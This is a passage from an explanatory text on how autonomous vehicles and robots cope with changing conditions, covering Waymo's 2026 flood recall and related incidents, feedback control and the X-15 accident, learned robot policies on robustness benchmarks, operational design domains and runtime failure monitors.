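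The calculation also depends on the sensor model. If the vehicle in front is a tall lorry, its wheels may be a poor guide to the depth. If the estimate misses half of all impassable water instead of 5%, pausing and then following it has an expected loss of about 2.3, more than twice that of stopping. Some ways of checking the depth are also dangerous, since a car that rolls into the edge of a flood may be unable to reverse out.

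Simpler planners never choose to look. A planner that treats the most likely state as certain would assume that the water is passable, which has a probability of 98%, and would have no reason to pause. A common shortcut called QMDP uses the whole belief, but it assumes that the machine will know the true state after its next action, whatever that action is. It therefore never selects an action just to gain information.

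### Why large problems have no exact solution in practice

The water example has two states, so one probability is enough to describe the belief. If a map has 100 places that may each be flooded or dry, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a complete belief includes a probability for each one.

The number of plans grows even faster, because a plan needs an action for every sequence of readings that might occur. With two possible readings at each step, a ten-step plan has 1,023 decision points. With three actions available at each point, there are about 10⁴⁸⁸ plans.

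Exact algorithms can discard most candidate plans without examining each one, but they are still too slow for large problems. Even with a limited number of steps, the general problem is PSPACE-hard, and every known exact method for problems this hard can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case.

Working planners therefore approximate. A typical one samples some possible futures from the current belief, searches a few seconds ahead, takes the first action of the best plan it finds, and starts again when new readings arrive. But sampling can miss rare events. If a planner draws 100 futures and the water has a 2% chance of being impassable, there is a 13% chance that no sample includes impassable water, in which case the planner treats the water as safe for that cycle.

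### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected flood water that it might not be able to cross and continued into it at reduced speed. The road's speed limit was 40 mph (64 km/h), according to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

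On 24 April, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- or sixth-generation driving system. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) takes this figure to be the size of Waymo's whole US fleet. According to the recall filing, the defect is that on higher-speed roads, a car that detects a potentially impassable flooded lane "may slow but not stop".

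An autonomous system can therefore detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. The San Antonio car's sensors and recognition software worked well enough to make it slow down, but it still took the wrong action.

In the filing, Waymo did not disclose the decision rule and left the field for the cause blank. Several explanations fit the description, and each fault would need a different repair. The software may have underestimated the probability that the water was impassable. It may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road, where a vehicle behind might hit the car, or overestimated how much safer slowing would make the water. It may also have followed a fixed instruction to slow down for water, without calculating any risks.

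Two of Waymo's other filings give more detail on how its software ranks competing concerns. The remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) includes giving freeway construction zones a more appropriate priority over other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which concerns stopped school buses, describes changing how the system prioritised keeping out of other vehicles' way.

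Waymo applied an interim remedy to every affected vehicle on the day of the San Antonio incident. The remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This makes the cars less likely to encounter a flooded road, but the filing describes no change to what they do if they encounter one.

Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it submitted the filing. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA listed "Remedy Not Supplied" and told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the remedy. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it was working on additional software safeguards.

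### Later floods in Atlanta and San Francisco

On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio incident, a storm in Atlanta developed too quickly for the interim remedy to work. An unoccupied Waymo car got stuck in flood water before the National Weather Service issued a flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

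According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Waymo said that only this car needed recovery and that the storm had delayed "a handful" of others. The company did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was riding in another Waymo car that day and said it got stuck three times. It first entered a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a stop, and took five to ten minutes to get out. It then got stuck under a bridge after choosing the right-hand lane, although the water was shallower on the left and other cars were getting through there. A customer service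 agent had to reverse it out of the car park and out from under the bridge.

If Knudsen's account is correct, the second of these incidents was a different failure from the one in San Antonio, where the car had slowed down. The software may not have detected the water at all, in which case a rule to stop for detected water would not have helped. At the bridge, the cars in the left-hand lane were useful evidence about the depth, like the vehicle in front in the invented example. There is no public record of whether the software used it.

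AccuWeather reported that by late May, Waymo had paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities because of flooding and forecasts of more rain. Service had already resumed in some of those cities.

In San Francisco, the most visible problem was that cars stopped. On 18 November 2026, downtown San Francisco had 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026) reports that at about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo car on Oak Street stopped in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few passable lanes and making the traffic jam worse. A passenger elsewhere in the city reported that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half.

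Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five of its cars were stuck on flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and company staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane, Infobae reports. Public accounts do not establish how many of the cars the software stopped and how many the water disabled.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) links these stoppages to the recall and suggests that the problem may be more complicated than it looks. Part of the complication is that the harm from stopping depends on where the car stops. The invented example set this harm at 1 everywhere, but a car that stops in the last passable lane also delays everyone behind it, including any ambulances. If the harm there is 10, the threshold for stopping rises from 0.5% to 5%,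 and turning off before reaching the water may be better than either stopping or driving on.

How much trouble a stop causes also depends on how many other cars stop. A single stranded car may get help quickly, but a storm can strand many at once, and they all need help from the same remote staff. The passenger whose car kept pulling over could no longer reach Waymo's support line, and he guessed that too many people were calling.

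Waymo paused its Bay Area service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time ahead of forecast storms. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company responded to the May recall by tightening weather limits and working on further software safeguards, but mentions no final remedy.

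## Feedback: how errors shrink or grow as the system acts

Once a planner has chosen a path, the machine has to follow it through gusts, slopes and slippery patches that the plan did not account for. It does this by feedback, which means measuring how far it has strayed and steering back. But corrections that are too strong or too late make the error grow.

### Correction and delay

Let e(t) be a delivery robot's distance from its planned line in cycle t. The simplest controller subtracts k times the error in each cycle:

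e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t)

The gain, k, is the fraction of its error that a robot corrects in each cycle. With a gain of 0.5, the error halves every cycle. With a gain of 1.5, the robot overshoots, so an error of 8 centimetres to the right becomes 4 to the left, then 2 to the right. The error still halves each cycle, but it switches sides. Above a gain of 2, each overshoot is bigger than the error before it, and the robot swings further and further out.

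The formula applies whatever caused the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crosswind pushes the robot 2 centimetres sideways every cycle. Without feedback, the robot would be 2 metres off its line after 100 cycles. With feedback, the error settles at 2/k centimetres, where the correction equals the push. For a gain of 0.5, that is 4 centimetres. A higher gain keeps the robot closer to the line but also turns more of the sensor's noise into movement. If the readings have independent errors with variance σ², the variance of the robot's position is kσ²/(2 − k). That is a third of σ² at a gain of 0.5 and three times σ² at 1.5.

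Now suppose that the camera images take a while to process, so each correction uses the error from one cycle earlier:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1)

The table shows what happens, in centimetres, after a bump knocks the robot 8 centimetres off its line in cycle 0.

| Cycle | Gain 1.5, no delay | Gain 1.5, one cycle late | Gain 0.5, one cycle late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | −4 | 8 | 8 |
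| 2 | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −10 | −2 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 14 | −2 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 29 | −1 |

In cycle 2, the robot in the middle column is already 4 centimetres past the line. Its next correction is still based on the 8-centimetre error from the previous cycle, so the robot drives on to 16 centimetres. The controller is the same as in the first column; only the age of its information differs.

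To find the limit, try a solution of the form e(t) = zᵗ, which gives

z² − z + k = 0

The two solutions multiply to k. When k is above 1/4, they are a complex pair, each of size √k, so the error oscillates and its swing changes by a factor of √k per cycle. The swing shrinks only if k is below 1. At k = 1.5 it grows by about 22% a cycle. Longer delays lower the limit on k further, to about 0.62 for two cycles and 0.28 for five. This is one reason the drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe runs its flight controller so much faster than its mapping.

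### When the surface or the load changes

The gain of the loop depends on both the gain set in the software, k, and how far the robot actually moves in response to a command. If a command meant to move the robot 1 centimetre moves it b centimetres, the robot behaves as if its gain were b × k.

Suppose engineers tune the delayed robot with a full load and choose a gain of 0.8, safely below 1. After it drops off its parcels, the same motor force moves it 1.3 times as far. The effective gain is now 1.04, and the robot weaves more and more widely, even though its code hasn't changed. On ice, where b might be 0.1, the effective gain falls to 0.08. The robot doesn't oscillate, but the 2-centimetre crosswind now pushes it 25 centimetres off its line instead of 2.5.

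Xu and colleagues point out that the surrounding water changes an underwater robot's stability margins and how well it can be steered, and that motion along one axis can cause motion along others. They also describe a longer feedback loop in which murky water degrades the sensing, the planner then chooses worse movements, and these push the controller towards unstable conditions, which makes the sensing worse again.

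### Robust and adaptive controllers

One remedy is robust control, which means choosing a single controller that works across a stated range of conditions. If b can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3, the delayed robot needs a gain below 1/1.3, or about 0.77. A gain of 0.6 keeps the effective gain between 0.06 and 0.78, so the error dies away for every fixed b in the range, without the robot having to measure b. However, the robot corrects errors slowly on ice, where the crosswind error rises to 33 centimetres.

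The guarantee also holds only within the range, and at b = 2 the robot would be unstable again. Rapid changes need a separate check, because in some systems switching back and forth between two stable loops can produce an unstable one.

The other remedy is adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts itself. It came out of aviation. According to lecture slides by Hovakimyan, an engineer at the University of Illinois, designers in the early 1950s wanted autopilots that worked across a wide range of altitudes and speeds, but no fixed gain was good enough for all of them. Some used a table of gains for different conditions, which works if somebody already knows the right gain for each. Others built controllers that changed their own settings in flight.

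An adaptive delivery robot could compare its commands with its movements, work out that b is 0.1 on the ice, and raise its gain to 6 so that the effective gain is 0.6. If it then rolled onto dry paving, the effective gain would be 6 until it updated its estimate. With one cycle of delay, the swing would grow about 2.4-fold per cycle, or nearly 90-fold in five cycles.

By the early 1980s, researchers had proved that certain adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the basic form of the machine's response. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), by Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein, tested such controllers on a simulated machine that broke this assumption. The machine responded mostly as the designer expected, but it also had a small, fast, well-damped response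 that the model left out. Every real machine has similar unmodeled responses. The controllers could become unstable when the command contained a fast oscillation or when a small disturbance persisted in the measurements. In the second case, the system could run normally for a long time before it diverged.

For example, suppose the delayed robot's adaptive rule adds 0.01 × e² to the gain in each cycle, where e is the measured error in centimetres, on the reasoning that any remaining error needs a stronger correction. Vibration keeps the measured error at about half a centimetre however well the robot steers. Because e² is never negative, the gain never falls, and it rises by about 0.0025 a cycle. Starting from 0.5, it passes the limit of 1 after about 200 cycles, or 20 seconds at ten cycles a second, so an engineer who watched only the first 15 seconds would see nothing wrong.

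Later designs stop adapting when the error is no larger than the expected noise, or keep pulling the gain back towards a safe default. Both methods help, but someone has to decide how much noise to expect and which default is safe, so adaptive control relies on a stated range of conditions too.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968, sometimes above almost all of the atmosphere. Only the third of the three aircraft had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96. Control surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the right gain depends on the pressure of the airflow. The MH-96 was supposed to adjust the gain automatically.

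On 15 November 1967, an X-15 aircraft broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reported that this was still the only loss of a crew in an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet (27 kilometres), the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading while ground controllers told Adams he was looking "real good". At 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

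After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The oscillation drove the control surfaces back and forth through their full range at their top speed of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the limit cycle started.

Such an oscillation is hard to escape partly because the surfaces have a top speed. A surface needs half a second to move 13 degrees, so bigger corrections arrive later, and late corrections at high gain reinforce the oscillation. NASA's reviewers analysed the oscillation with a pencil-and-paper technique, the describing function, which approximates a speed-limited component by a gain and a delay that depend on the size of the swing (NASA, 2015). Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, said that designers who relied only on simulation might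 not have found the oscillation.

Barshi and his colleagues conclude that electrical arcing started the accident and that loads from the oscillation induced by the MH-96, the adaptive controller, destroyed the aircraft. They list two contributing factors: the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, and a design that let a failure in the system interfere with the pilot's control. The causal factors they identify are that managers had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment, and that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to the danger. The flight would very probably have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. The oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control, as the procedure required.

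According to NASA, the wingtip experiment had flown at lower altitudes without incident, and its designers assumed it would work everywhere. They didn't know that its motor contained a high-voltage part, which arced in thin air. The motor and the controller failed in related ways, since each had worked well in the conditions where people had tested it.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the X-15's abnormal behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, and offered a "provably correct" replacement controller. Such a proof covers the aircraft described by its equations, so it would not have covered an arcing motor unless the equations included one.

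NASA still uses adaptive control, though more cautiously. For its Space Launch System rocket, it chose a fixed-gain controller with an added adaptive part that raises the gain when the rocket strays too far and lowers it when an unwanted oscillation appears. In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion over more than 100 trajectories, some with deliberately extreme conditions.

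### Compounding errors in learned policies

Many newer robots learn their corrections from examples. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a neural network learns to reproduce the person's action in each situation. The demonstrator is usually good at the task, so the recordings contain few mistakes or recoveries. If the robot's gripper drifts 5 centimetres to one side of a cup, it may be somewhere the demonstrator never went. The network has no example of how to get back from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong action moves the gripper even further from the situations in the recordings.

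Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the probability that the policy errs at a step, measured in the situations that the expert visits. If each step costs at most 1, then

J(learned) ≤ J(expert) + ε·T²

where J is the expected total cost. The square arises because a longer task offers more chances for a first error and also leaves more steps for that error to spoil. An error at the first step can spoil all T steps, an error at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. The expected damage is then at most about ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is roughly half of ε·T².

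With a hypothetical error rate of 0.1% per step, a policy that doesn't recover from errors could lose about 5 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task. A policy that recovered immediately from every error would lose only 0.1 and 0.2. So an error rate measured on the expert's recordings is a poor guide to performance on a long task unless one also knows whether the policy can recover.

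The bound is a worst case, and some tasks tolerate errors. A robot sliding a box along a wall can steer badly for a while because the wall keeps the box in line. But in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) names compounding errors and distribution shift among the main things that undermine learned robots once they leave the laboratory.

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. The robot runs its own imperfect policy, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action. The engineers add these labels to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat, so the data come to include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

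With DAgger, the extra cost grows roughly as u·ε·T, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches. If a mistake never adds more than 5 steps, doubling the length of the task only doubles the extra cost. If a mistake can't be undone, as when the cup falls off the table, u is as large as the rest of the task, and the extra cost again grows with the square of T. DAgger also requires the robot to make mistakes to learn from them, which is acceptable with a plastic cup but much less so with a car.

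### Training in randomised simulation

Mistakes in a simulator do no physical damage. *Real2Worlds2Real*, a 2026 system that builds simulated worlds from real scenes, takes advantage of this with a form of DAgger in which software collects corrective demonstrations from failed attempts. It also tests the broader idea of domain randomisation, in which engineers train the policy in many versions of the simulator with different objects, layouts, lighting, friction or delays. They hope the policy will then respond to the real world as if it were one more version.

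In a cup-stacking task, success in 100 unseen scenes improved steadily as 1,000 demonstrations were spread across more simulated worlds, from 10 to 1,000. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the gain came from their variety. Adding demonstrations in a fixed set of worlds helped at first, but the benefit then levelled off.

Randomised training resembles robust control, but it does not guarantee stability at every point in the range, as a robust controller must, because training usually improves an average. If 1% of the simulated runs take place on ice and the policy fails all of them, its average score drops by only one point, and training may raise the average more easily by improving other runs. Widening the range can also make a policy too cautious on ordinary ground, just as a gain of 0.6 made the delivery robot sluggish. Some learned policies infer the surface from their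 recent history. This is a learned form of adaptive control, and it can lag behind a sudden change in the same way.

Engineers also have to choose what to randomise. A simulator that uses a thousand friction values but always mounts the camera rigidly will not prepare a robot for a loose camera. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) used real robot arms to test policies trained with simulated data, changing one feature of the scene at a time. Extra objects on the table reduced success the most, and changes in lighting the least.

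### Robot policies in changed scenes

The most detailed tests so far concern vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce the movements of a robot arm. Many score above 95% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered those tasks in seven ways, one at a time, to build a benchmark of 10,030 variants. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of three of the policies tested.

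| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 68.9 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 69.0 | 31.9 |

The three policies have almost equal results in the first column but very different results in the others. The paper calls the changes "modest", which is fair for a camera turned by 2 degrees but less so for one moved to twice its original distance.

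Further tests suggest why the policies fail. When Fei and colleagues blanked out the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without it on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to keep fetching the original one.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a starker version of the same result. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIBERO tests policies on the tasks it trains them on, with differences in object position too small to see. When they moved the objects further, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90% to zero. A newer policy, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for the place where it had been and closed its gripper there.

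An arm that grasps at empty air is barely using feedback. It has a camera and nominally runs in a closed loop, but in practice it repeats a memorised movement. This may be why a high score can collapse instead of declining gradually. The figures for object layout in *LIBERO-Plus* are milder partly because it mixes cases with moved targets and cases with extra clutter, and several policies coped with clutter quite well.

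Newer policies do better, though unevenly. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% across all the *LIBERO-Plus* variants without extra training, but only 65.67% when the camera moves. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) scores 96.2% when the starting pose changes, but only 60.9% when the camera moves and 58.4% when the layout changes. Another, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), loses less than two points to changes in lighting or background or to sensor noise, but falls to 9.8% when the camera moves.

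Physical robots show a similar pattern. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that success over five tasks fell from 49 out of 50 attempts to 46 when the room was dimmed from about 300 lux to 27. That drop could easily be chance. All three extra failures came from one task, where seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Rotating the camera view by about 13 degrees cut success to 11 out of 50, which chance can't explain.

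Part of the apparent resistance to dim light may be due to the camera. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a low-cost arm in normal light and in about an eleventh of that light, with 80 runs in all. The recorded images were barely darker in the dim condition because the cameras had compensated, so the policies hardly faced a change. This compensation would be more of a problem on a fast-moving robot if it came from a longer exposure, which blurs motion.

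Which camera moves also matters. In *LIBERO-Plus*, a second camera on the robot's wrist made policies much less sensitive to changes in the main view. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, moved both cameras and found that policies tolerated changes to the external one but usually needed the wrist camera close to its normal position.

Most of these experiments change one thing at a time. In the real-robot test in *RoboSnap* (2026), for example, researchers move an object by 10 centimetres, switch off the room light or cover the table with a cloth, so that they can tell which change caused a failure. In a new home, all of these can change at once. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials each, and it did consistently worse than expected from the separate effects. If two changes each left 80% of the successes intact, for example, fewer than 64% (80%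 of 80%) would survive both.

### How far broader training helps

Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its total score on *LIBERO-Plus* rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose. The same automated process produced the training data and the test, so the camera result shows that a policy can learn a kind of change it has practised. The result is weaker evidence about changes that the process did not generate.

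Some kinds of variety take a lot of training to handle. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), success under a changed viewpoint rose from 27% to 43% as the number of training environments went from 100 to 10,000, or about 8 points for every tenfold increase. If that trend continued, which nobody has tested, reaching 90% would take nearly a million times more environments than the 10,000 used.

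The real-world evidence is more encouraging. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) reports tests in which robots drove 125 kilometres in four countries. A policy trained on a lot of data from many places did better in an unfamiliar environment than one trained specifically for that environment. More data from places already in the training set soon stopped helping. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study of handheld grippers with the same result. Guided by this result, four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon to train policies that succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks, in new places with new objects.

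Researchers disagree about which kinds of variety matter in training. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) accepts that different environments and objects are crucial but argues that other kinds of diversity may help less or even hinder learning. *Physical AI* cites work in which training on many computer-generated robot bodies produced a policy that ran on two real robots without further training. The two findings are compatible if variety mainly helps a system handle changes in whatever was varied. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) provides direct evidence for this. Training on more scenes with a single object raised success in unseen scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. On unseen objects, the same training made both methods perform worse than the policy they had started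 from, although one recovered as the number of scenes grew.

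## Restricting the environment and falling back when it changes

Training on varied data prepares a machine for only some changes in its surroundings, so designers also restrict where and when it may operate. They also decide what it should do when conditions move outside those limits.

### The operational design domain

A road vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to operate. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, includes weather, geography, time of day and the features of roads and traffic among these conditions. The level determines whether the driver or the car must respond when the car leaves its domain. A Level 3 car can alert a human driver to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, has to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help, usually by stopping somewhere safe.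 Only a Level 5 car would need no such limits, because it could drive wherever a person can.

ISO 34503, a standard from 2023, gives engineers a common structure for writing the limits down. It divides them into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which include other traffic and the car's own speed. An invented entry for a robotaxi might look like this:

| Part | Limit | How the car checks it |
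|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped city streets, no freeways | Its position on the map |
| Environmental conditions | At most light rain, no flooding, mobile network available | Rain sensor, forecasts, cameras, signal strength |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed up to 65 km/h | Wheel speed |

The engineer must also decide whether the car may drive in conditions the list leaves out. If everything not excluded is permitted, the car is allowed to drive through volcanic ash simply because nobody thought to exclude it. An unexpected parade, however, puts the car outside its domain if it may drive only in listed conditions. Regulators can also narrow a domain. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

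### Limits that are hard to sense

A car can check its position, speed and the time of day almost continuously, but rain is harder to measure. Forecasters often call rain light if less than 2.5 millimetres falls in an hour. A common type of rain gauge registers water in steps of 0.2 millimetres, so at 2.5 millimetres an hour it takes nearly five minutes to produce one reading. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 4 kilometres. A windscreen sensor reacts much faster, but it measures drops on the glass, and their number also depends on the car's speed and on spray from lorries.

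Neither sensor measures how far the car can detect objects or how well its tyres grip, which matter most. An engineer could instead write part of the limit in those terms. For example, the rule might require the lidar to detect a lamp post 80 metres away, which the car can test using posts on its map.

Flooding is even harder to detect, because the water's surface hides its depth and a weather alert may cover a whole county without identifying a flooded underpass. Waymo's flooded-road recall showed that detecting a flood may not be enough.

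The car also has to recognise an approaching limit early enough to leave the road. If freeway exits are 5 kilometres apart, a car at 100 km/h may be three minutes from the next one. If it is not allowed to drive in heavy rain, it therefore has to predict the rain at least three minutes ahead. Small fluctuations in rainfall near the limit could make the car pull over and set off again repeatedly. Engineers can prevent most of this by using two thresholds, so that the car stops when rainfall reaches 2.5 millimetres an hour but resumes only below 1.5, although this makes the stops longer.

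### Known and unknown scenarios

A car can cause harm even when every part works as designed, because the design doesn't cope with a particular situation. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A red light in clear weather | Low sun that hides a red light |
| Unknown | A strange vehicle that the car happens to avoid | An untested combination of events that causes a crash |

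Engineers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by improving the design or by excluding the scenario from the operational design domain (ODD). They can't address an unknown scenario individually until testing or experience reveals it. But excluding a whole class of conditions, such as freeway driving, also removes the dangers in that class that nobody has identified.

The classification can also depend on scale. One dark traffic signal may be a known and safe scenario for a car, while hundreds of dark signals at once may be unknown and unsafe for a fleet.

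### Limits on task, place, area and time

For autonomous weapons, the ICRC argues for limits on the task, the environment, the area of operation and how long the weapon operates. It observes that armed forces already apply such limits to most existing weapons. These mainly protect ships, bases or territory from incoming projectiles, and attack objects or vehicles. Operators use them at sea or around military bases, where there are fewer civilians, and generally switch on the autonomous mode for limited periods. Most stay in one place, and a human can nearly always intervene.

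Duration matters because a longer mission leaves more time for conditions to change. If a dangerous condition arises at random λ times an hour on average, the probability of meeting it at least once in T hours is

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

A condition that arises once every 100 hours on average has a 1% chance of occurring in any one hour, but a 63% chance of occurring at least once over 100 hours.

Splitting the work into 100 one-hour missions helps because someone can check for the condition before each start, though it doesn't change the 63%. Suppose the condition, once it arises, lasts until a person notices and deals with it. In a single 100-hour mission with no checks, the machine operates in the dangerous condition for about 37 hours on average. With a perfect check before every hour, the average total is about 30 minutes. A small area also helps, because people can inspect it more thoroughly.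 A time limit helps much less if the check misses the condition.

### The cost of limits, and the case for adaptation

Restrictions make a system less useful, often when people most want it. A delivery robot that stays indoors in the rain is unavailable when customers least want to walk to the shop. The limits also need margins for error. If it rains in 10% of hours but the operator, unsure of the forecasts, suspends service in 25%, the robot loses more dry hours than wet ones. It also collects no data on operating in the rain.

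A more basic objection is that no set of limits keeps out everything unforeseen. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, give several reasons. People invent new objects after a system is built, owners use it in unfamiliar places, attackers look for whatever the designers overlooked, and events can combine in too many ways to analyse. A system should therefore have general ways of responding well the first time it meets something unforeseen.

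Some of their proposals are high-level rules, such as slowing down when the machine can't interpret what is happening. Others involve gathering information. A factory vehicle that finds an unknown object in its way could prod it gently to check whether it is an empty box. A car in an empty lane beside a long queue could infer that its own lane is blocked and join the queue. A machine should also detect when it keeps repeating an action that doesn't work, and ask for help.

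The paper illustrates these design principles with examples but reports no tests of them. Each principle also raises a problem described earlier. A rule about danger works only if the software can classify something as dangerous, and a car that copies other drivers may follow them into a flood. The ICRC accepts that complex environments require more adaptable machines, but points out that adaptability usually requires more complex software, which makes the machines' behaviour harder to predict.

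Limiting the conditions in which a machine operates reduces the number of surprises, and adaptation may help with those that remain. The two approaches conflict when designers use the machine's adaptability to justify a wider range of conditions. That justification is weak until tests show that the machine handles situations its designers didn't prepare it for.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is separate software that watches a system while it operates and raises an alarm if something seems wrong. One kind looks for unfamiliar input, for example by measuring how far a camera image differs from those recorded in successful runs. Such a monitor can raise false alarms, because a machine may cope well with something unfamiliar. Agia tested three of these monitors on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. The boxes had unfamiliar sizes and shapes, but the robots still succeeded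 41% of the time. All three monitors flagged every run, so their alarms did not distinguish failures from successes.

Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, checks the robot's behaviour instead. The robot's policy plans several moves ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. When a robot is working normally, the plans for the overlapping period tend to agree. A robot in trouble may plan to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. Sentinel adds up these disagreements:

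score = sum over successive plans of D(old plan, new plan)

The policy can choose randomly between several good options, so comparing one planned path with the next could mislead. D therefore measures the difference between the two probability distributions over plans. Sentinel raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

This check misses a robot that consistently does the wrong thing. Sentinel therefore also sends video of the robot to a vision-language model, which assesses whether the task is progressing. The model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a robot stalled in front of a box but far too slow for a car.

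In a test with a real robot that pushed a chair, the consistency check detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The video check detected nine failures with no false alarms. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm. The sample is small, so the true detection rate of the combined checks could be as low as 69% and their false-alarm rate as high as 45%.

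In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) develops a related check in which a robot's learned skills predict both its movements and their effects. For example, a robot might predict that a cup will be on the shelf when the task is done. The robot can then monitor its progress and make a new plan if something goes wrong, provided its list of possible effects includes what happened.

### Detection against false alarms

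Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more failures, and sooner, but also interrupts more successful runs. Agia sets the threshold from the scores of successful runs, so that only a chosen share of similar runs should exceed it. The method needs no examples of failure, but without them it cannot guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

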